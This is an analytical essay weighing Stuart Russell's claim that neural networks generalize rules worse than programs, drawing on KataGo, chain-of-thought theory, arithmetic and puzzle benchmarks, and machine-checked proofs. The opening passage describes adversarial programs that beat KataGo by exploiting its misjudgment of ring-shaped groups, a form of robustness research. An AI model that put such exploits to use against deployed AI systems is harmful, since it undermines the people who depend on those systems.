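The transformer tested whether convolution was to blame. It learned entirely from its own games and, by the team's estimate, played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at a much higher number of visits. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of this work, had suspected convolution and wrote, "looks like I was wrong". Tseng and colleagues suggest that the cause is either self-play, since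 a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions, or deep learning more generally. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

The network's design still seems to make some difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks cut an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%. Tseng and colleagues describe an earlier version of this network as more robust but still vulnerable. Convolution may therefore make the problem worse without being its only cause.

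After these tests, KataGo's website announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, and according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a major transformer-based design had followed by August. Neither announcement mentions rings, and nobody seems to have published an attack on these networks. In the undated interview, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. There are too many combinations of liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups for hand-picked examples to cover.

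### How well the result supports Russell

The failure is close to what Russell's argument predicts. KataGo had played millions of games and was far stronger than any human, yet it misjudged connected groups that were about to run out of liberties. After extra training, it still failed on new versions of the same shape. Wu says people can often learn the idea from a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of many different combinations.

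If Wu's first explanation is right, there is also reason to think the language used to express the rule matters. A solid block of four stones is a small ring, and a program that kept no record of visited stones would get stuck on it. Such blocks are common, so anyone testing the program would soon find the mistake. The simplest fix is to keep a record, which also works for large rings. A network can instead learn to recognize small rings separately and keep the faulty method for large ones, which is the kind of partial learning Russell describes.

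But KataGo did not have to learn the rule of capture, because ordinary code applies the rules, including in every position that the search examines. Ordinary code also marks, in the network's input, which stones belong to groups with exactly one, two or three liberties. Even with this information, KataGo, playing without search against an earlier version of the adversary, often filled one of the last two liberties of a large group and lost the group on the next move. Most of those groups were not rings.

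KataGo misjudged life and death, meaning whether a group will survive if both sides play well. That depends on the group's liberties, but also on its eyes, possible captures nearby and the order of moves. A short program could in principle find the answer by trying every line of play, but it would take far too long, and nobody knows a short program that is both fast and always right. Russell's contrast between a few lines of code and an enormous circuit therefore holds for the capture rule, but not for this harder judgement.

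Network size is also an unlikely explanation. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels each, while KataGo's had 40 blocks with 256. With a modest amount of search, the smaller network evaluated rings well enough to win by capturing them, though it sometimes failed to capture them when it could. It had trained on games full of such positions, which were rare in KataGo's training games. This suggests that the training games mattered more than the size of the circuit.

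Gary Marcus, who appeared with Russell on Sam Harris's podcast, has criticized neural networks since the 1990s for doing well near their training examples but badly far from them, and he sees the defeats as another case of this. His explanation fits the evidence more easily than Russell's because it depends only on the rings being rare in training, not on the length of circuits. But it doesn't explain why networks generalize so narrowly, which Russell's argument is one attempt to do.

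On LessWrong, several replies questioned how much the attack proved. One commenter objected to the claim that Go had been "unsolved", since nobody had ever solved it in the mathematical sense. The same commenter thought the attack was specific to KataGo, but withdrew this after the team pointed to the wins against other programs. Another objection was that the weakness had really been found by a training run, which used a sizable fraction of the computing power used to train KataGo, rather than by a human. The commenter asked whether it would count as beating the chess champion Magnus Carlsen if someone could query a simulation of him millions of times and train a program against it.

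Wu notes that an unusual ring can also fool people at first, and almost any player might have some weakness that millions of trial games would expose. But a person who lost a large ring this way would probably watch for it in the next game. KataGo's network stays fixed between training runs, so Pelrine could use the same plan against the same bot repeatedly.

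## Whether step-by-step reasoning and code writing answer the argument

KataGo's network evaluates a position in one pass and saves no intermediate results for later passes. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. The network is still a circuit, but a few lines of ordinary code run it in a loop, with the text as its memory. If a circuit in a loop can carry out a program, Russell's contrast between circuits and programs doesn't apply to the system as a whole.

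### Multiplying with a fixed circuit

Take 47 × 36. A model that works it out on paper might write:

```
7 × 6 = 42            write 2, carry 4
4 × 6 + 4 = 28        first row: 282
7 × 3 = 21            write 1, carry 2
4 × 3 + 2 = 14        second row: 141, shifted to 1410
282 + 1410 = 1692
```

Each of the first four lines requires a one-digit product, a small addition and reading the previous carry. The final addition can also be done one digit at a time. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 one-digit products and multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400, but the same weights can compute them all, so longer numbers require more text without requiring a larger circuit.

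A model could also apply the capture rule in Go this way, without the circuit of 360,000 gates. It could write one line for each neighbour that the program checks, at most 1,368 lines on a full-size board, and look back through them to avoid counting a stone twice.

Merrill and Sabharwal made this idea precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). They showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, even though the machine can overwrite its tape and the transformer can only add to its text. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer uses attention, in a fixed number of layers, to add up all the moves so far and then find the last symbol written at that position.

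The power of such a transformer depends on how many steps it may write. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer with a slightly modified design can recognize any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time. These include multiplication, connectivity and most of the problems that everyday algorithms solve.

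This also answers Russell's separate argument that a fixed number of layers keeps a language model from deliberating for long. But the theorem shows only what a model could do with the right weights, and gives no reason to think that training will find them. It also assumes that every step is correct and that the text can be as long as the problem needs.

### Arithmetic and puzzles in practice

Russell's argument depends on the gap between what deep networks could do in theory and what they do in practice. In the March 2023 episode of Harris's podcast, either Russell or Gary Marcus (the published summary doesn't show which) accepted that deep networks might in theory act as a Turing machine, but argued that in practice they don't. The conversation also covered a model that had trained on many multiplication problems and still failed at four-digit ones.

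Two years later, Bai, Pres and colleagues studied that failure in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025). A small transformer trained only on four-digit problems and their answers got fewer than 1% right. They then trained the same design on problems with the working written out, gradually removing the working until the network had to answer directly, and it got every problem right. As with connectivity, the circuit was big enough, but ordinary training had found a poor solution. This is consistent with theory, because multiplication belongs to TC0.

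Models that write out their working have got steadily better at long multiplication. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, tested several without a calculator or code. GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits by four. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, managed about nine by nine in September 2024, and o3-mini managed about 13 by 13 in February 2025. Long multiplication at those three sizes takes 16, 81 and 169 one-digit products. This is real progress, but a child who has properly learned long multiplication can apply the method to numbers of any length, though the chance of a slip grows as the numbers get longer.

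Slips matter a great deal in long calculations. If each step is right with probability p, and nothing catches the mistakes, the chance of getting n steps right is p^n. A model that is right 99% of the time per step has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. That rises to about 690 steps at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. So a model that fails on a long problem may still have the rule but apply it slightly unreliably.

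The Tower of Hanoi has been the usual test case. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, but the program that lists them is tiny:

```
def move(n, a, b, c):
    if n > 0:
        move(n-1, a, c, b)
        print(a, "to", b)
        move(n-1, c, b, a)
```

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models of the time on this puzzle and three others. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and near that point the models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Putting the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle of 11, a type that Shojaee and colleagues thought was probably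 rarer in its training data.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models were allowed to write, and that some of the river crossings had no solution. Both points are correct, but they don't explain every failure. The models also failed with ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves and would have fitted within the limit. Lawsen also found that models which could not list the moves for 15 disks could write a program that listed them.

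In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they find one. They gave each model a table of words and numbers, and asked it to look up one word after another and keep a running total. GPT-5, writing out its reasoning, managed more than 1,000 steps, while the next best model managed 432. Unlike an ordinary computer, models became more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the text, although writing out the reasoning reduced this effect.

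These results weaken the reply that Russell and Marcus made in 2023. Trained networks carry out general procedures in practice, for hundreds or thousands of steps, but less reliably than a computer would. They are also better at familiar procedures than at rare ones.

One way to get reliability is to run the loop in ordinary code instead of in the model. Meyerson and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), and solved a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Their code kept track of the position and prompted a small language model for one move at a time, with several copies of the model voting on each move. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the result shows that a carefully built system can execute a million steps reliably, not that a model can work out the strategy itself.

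### When the model writes the program

Writing code is a different answer to Russell, because the network doesn't have to carry out the rule itself. It writes the five lines above, a computer runs them, and the computer gets 20 disks right as easily as three. By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, by writing programs, running them, reading the error messages and trying again.

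A natural reply in Russell's defense is that having models write and run code concedes his point. The program contains the general rule, an ordinary processor runs the loop, and engineers gave models these tools partly because networks are bad at long calculations. That seems right as a description of what the finished system consists of.

But Russell's argument is also about how much data a network needs to learn a rule. A network that writes the capture program only has to produce about 400 characters. It doesn't need to contain a circuit that applies the rule to every possible board. Once a network can write general knowledge as text, the size of the equivalent circuit is no longer a good measure of how hard that knowledge is to learn.

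For something as common as Hanoi or the capture rule, the model is quite possibly only repeating code that people have already written. Russell warned more generally, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum in December 2023, that an answer which looks original may come from blending existing answers from nearby sources. The mathematics of 2026 is the best test of this because there was no existing answer to copy.

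### Proofs that a program can check

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check each step. Earlier that month, it had released 722 manuscripts. According to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), each one solved a well-known open problem.

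On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof, written in Lean, is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

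Like first-order logic, Lean has variables and "for all", so it is the kind of language in which Russell thinks general knowledge should be expressed. A deep network used it to state and prove things that nobody had proved before, though not concisely. The model's explanation of the Riemann proof exceeds 250,000 pages, more than twice Russell's figure for the rules of chess in propositional logic. De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that this one gives none. That is a reasonable complaint about the proof's value to mathematicians, but it doesn't bear on whether a network can arrive at general truths.

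The checker, an ordinary program, is essential here because it rejects wrong steps and the model tries again, so mistakes no longer pile up as they do in unaided arithmetic. Russell had recommended something similar for safety reasons in his July 2024 talk. He described "formal oracles", AI systems whose only job is to choose the next mathematically correct step in a proof. He thought they would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still enormously valuable. The division of labour here is similar, although Claude is much less restricted than a formal oracle and Alpöge's prompting also played a part.

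It also suggests that models should be weaker on tasks where there is no test and they have to rely on their own judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues measured how steady that judgement is, using 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. A program that contained the right rule would still answer correctly if someone reworded the question. But the exam drew on questions that some model had already got wrong, so it is a poor guide to how often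 models fail in general.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This fits poorly with Russell's expectation that deep learning would handle perception and leave reasoning to other methods, since the networks did better at reasoning than at perception on this exam. But the result is consistent with the difference between one pass and many, because a model that misreads a picture at the start gains little from further reasoning based on that misreading.

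Russell is right that general AI needs programs, if that means loops, external memory and exact execution. But the argument that this requires a new approach to AI looks much weaker than it did in 2023, because researchers got those programs by training networks to write them.

### Russell, Norvig and the AAAI panel

Russell has become somewhat more doubtful about language models. In the December 2023 statement he called them "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle", and said nobody yet knew the shape of the piece or what else the puzzle needed. He warned against complacency, because many groups were already building agents with language models as components. By the July 2024 talk he thought they might be a detour on the route to AGI.

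Peter Norvig, his co-author on the textbook, disagrees. Russell said in that talk that Norvig thinks the field has created the basic template of AGI, as the Wright brothers did for the aeroplane. Norvig had made the case with Blaise Agüera y Arcas in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), which compared the leading models to ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, and later machines improved on it enormously, but it was already general-purpose.

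Russell answered with a joke about aviation. In his version of history, the industry gives up on the Wrights' machine and breeds larger and larger birds until they can carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify them because in every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The joke is mainly about safety, and the birds in it can fly.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because a template can leave room for a great deal of improvement and a piece of the puzzle may be large. They differ over whether the missing parts are additions to a language model or ideas that would replace it. Tools, long reasoning and proof checkers are all additions, so the developments of the last two years favor Norvig's position.

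Many researchers shared Russell's doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and Russell was a member of the panel. Of those who responded, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not mention circuits, and people could have given that answer because of concerns about data, memory or physical experience. It is also unclear whether a model that writes and runs its own programs counts as a scaled-up version of the approaches of early 2025.

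Russell has since repeated his view. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that language models "may have reached pretty much the plateau" because companies had used up the high-quality text. In February 2026, according to Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, he said he had "never really bought into this scaling argument".

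He also restated the circuit argument that month on the AI Futures podcast. Stellar Moments' summary of the interview quotes him calling programs "massively more expressive and capable than circuits". He rejected the idea that scaling up reasoning models would succeed where scaling up language models had not, and said that AI systems might need four or five billion examples to learn what a person learns from four or five. The summary doesn't include a reply to the point that a reasoning model is a circuit in a loop.

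He was also sceptical about coding, where he thought independent studies had shown that the productivity gains might be illusory. A study by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, supported this view at the time. It found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer over their work when they used the AI tools of early 2025. But the tools have changed a great deal since then, and productivity depends on how long people spend checking and repairing code as well as on what the model can write. He made all these remarks before the mathematics of the autumn.

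Russell's objection that deep learning needs too much data has held up best. A trained model can pick up a new rule from a paragraph of instructions, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. People also rely on prior knowledge when they learn from four or five examples, but neither the proofs nor the coding results show that networks can learn from anywhere near as little data as people do.

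### The 2022 forecast so far

Russell's forecast of a return to modular systems runs until about 2032, but nearly five years in, the field has mostly moved away from them. In the leading systems, a large central network does the planning and reasoning as well as the perception, and probabilistic programming plays little part.

Some of his reasons for expecting the change are weaker now because language models have acquired the advantages he had in mind. People routinely give models knowledge by typing instructions, and models can often generalize from a few examples in a prompt. Neither method is as dependable as a rule in a database, but both work well enough to remove much of the reason to switch. In the same essay, Russell called it "overly optimistic" to suggest that AI simply needed more data or computing power, though he allowed that progress in language might lead to capable personal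 assistants and tutors.

The outline of Russell's interview with The Gradient includes a milder prediction, that the deep learning and traditional AI communities will adopt each other's ideas. Models that call on code, search and proof checkers are a fair example, so this prediction has held up better. They differ somewhat from his forecast, because the network controls when these parts run and often writes them itself, whereas he expected people to build the system from components with well-defined meanings.

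The forecast could still come true for economic reasons. Russell told Whitworth he saw a 75% chance of the AI bubble bursting, and hoped a decade of respite would follow in which the field could turn to safer designs. If investors pulled out, researchers might have more reason to look for methods that need less data and computing. So far, though, the forecast is well behind schedule, and the limits of circuits have not forced the change he expected.
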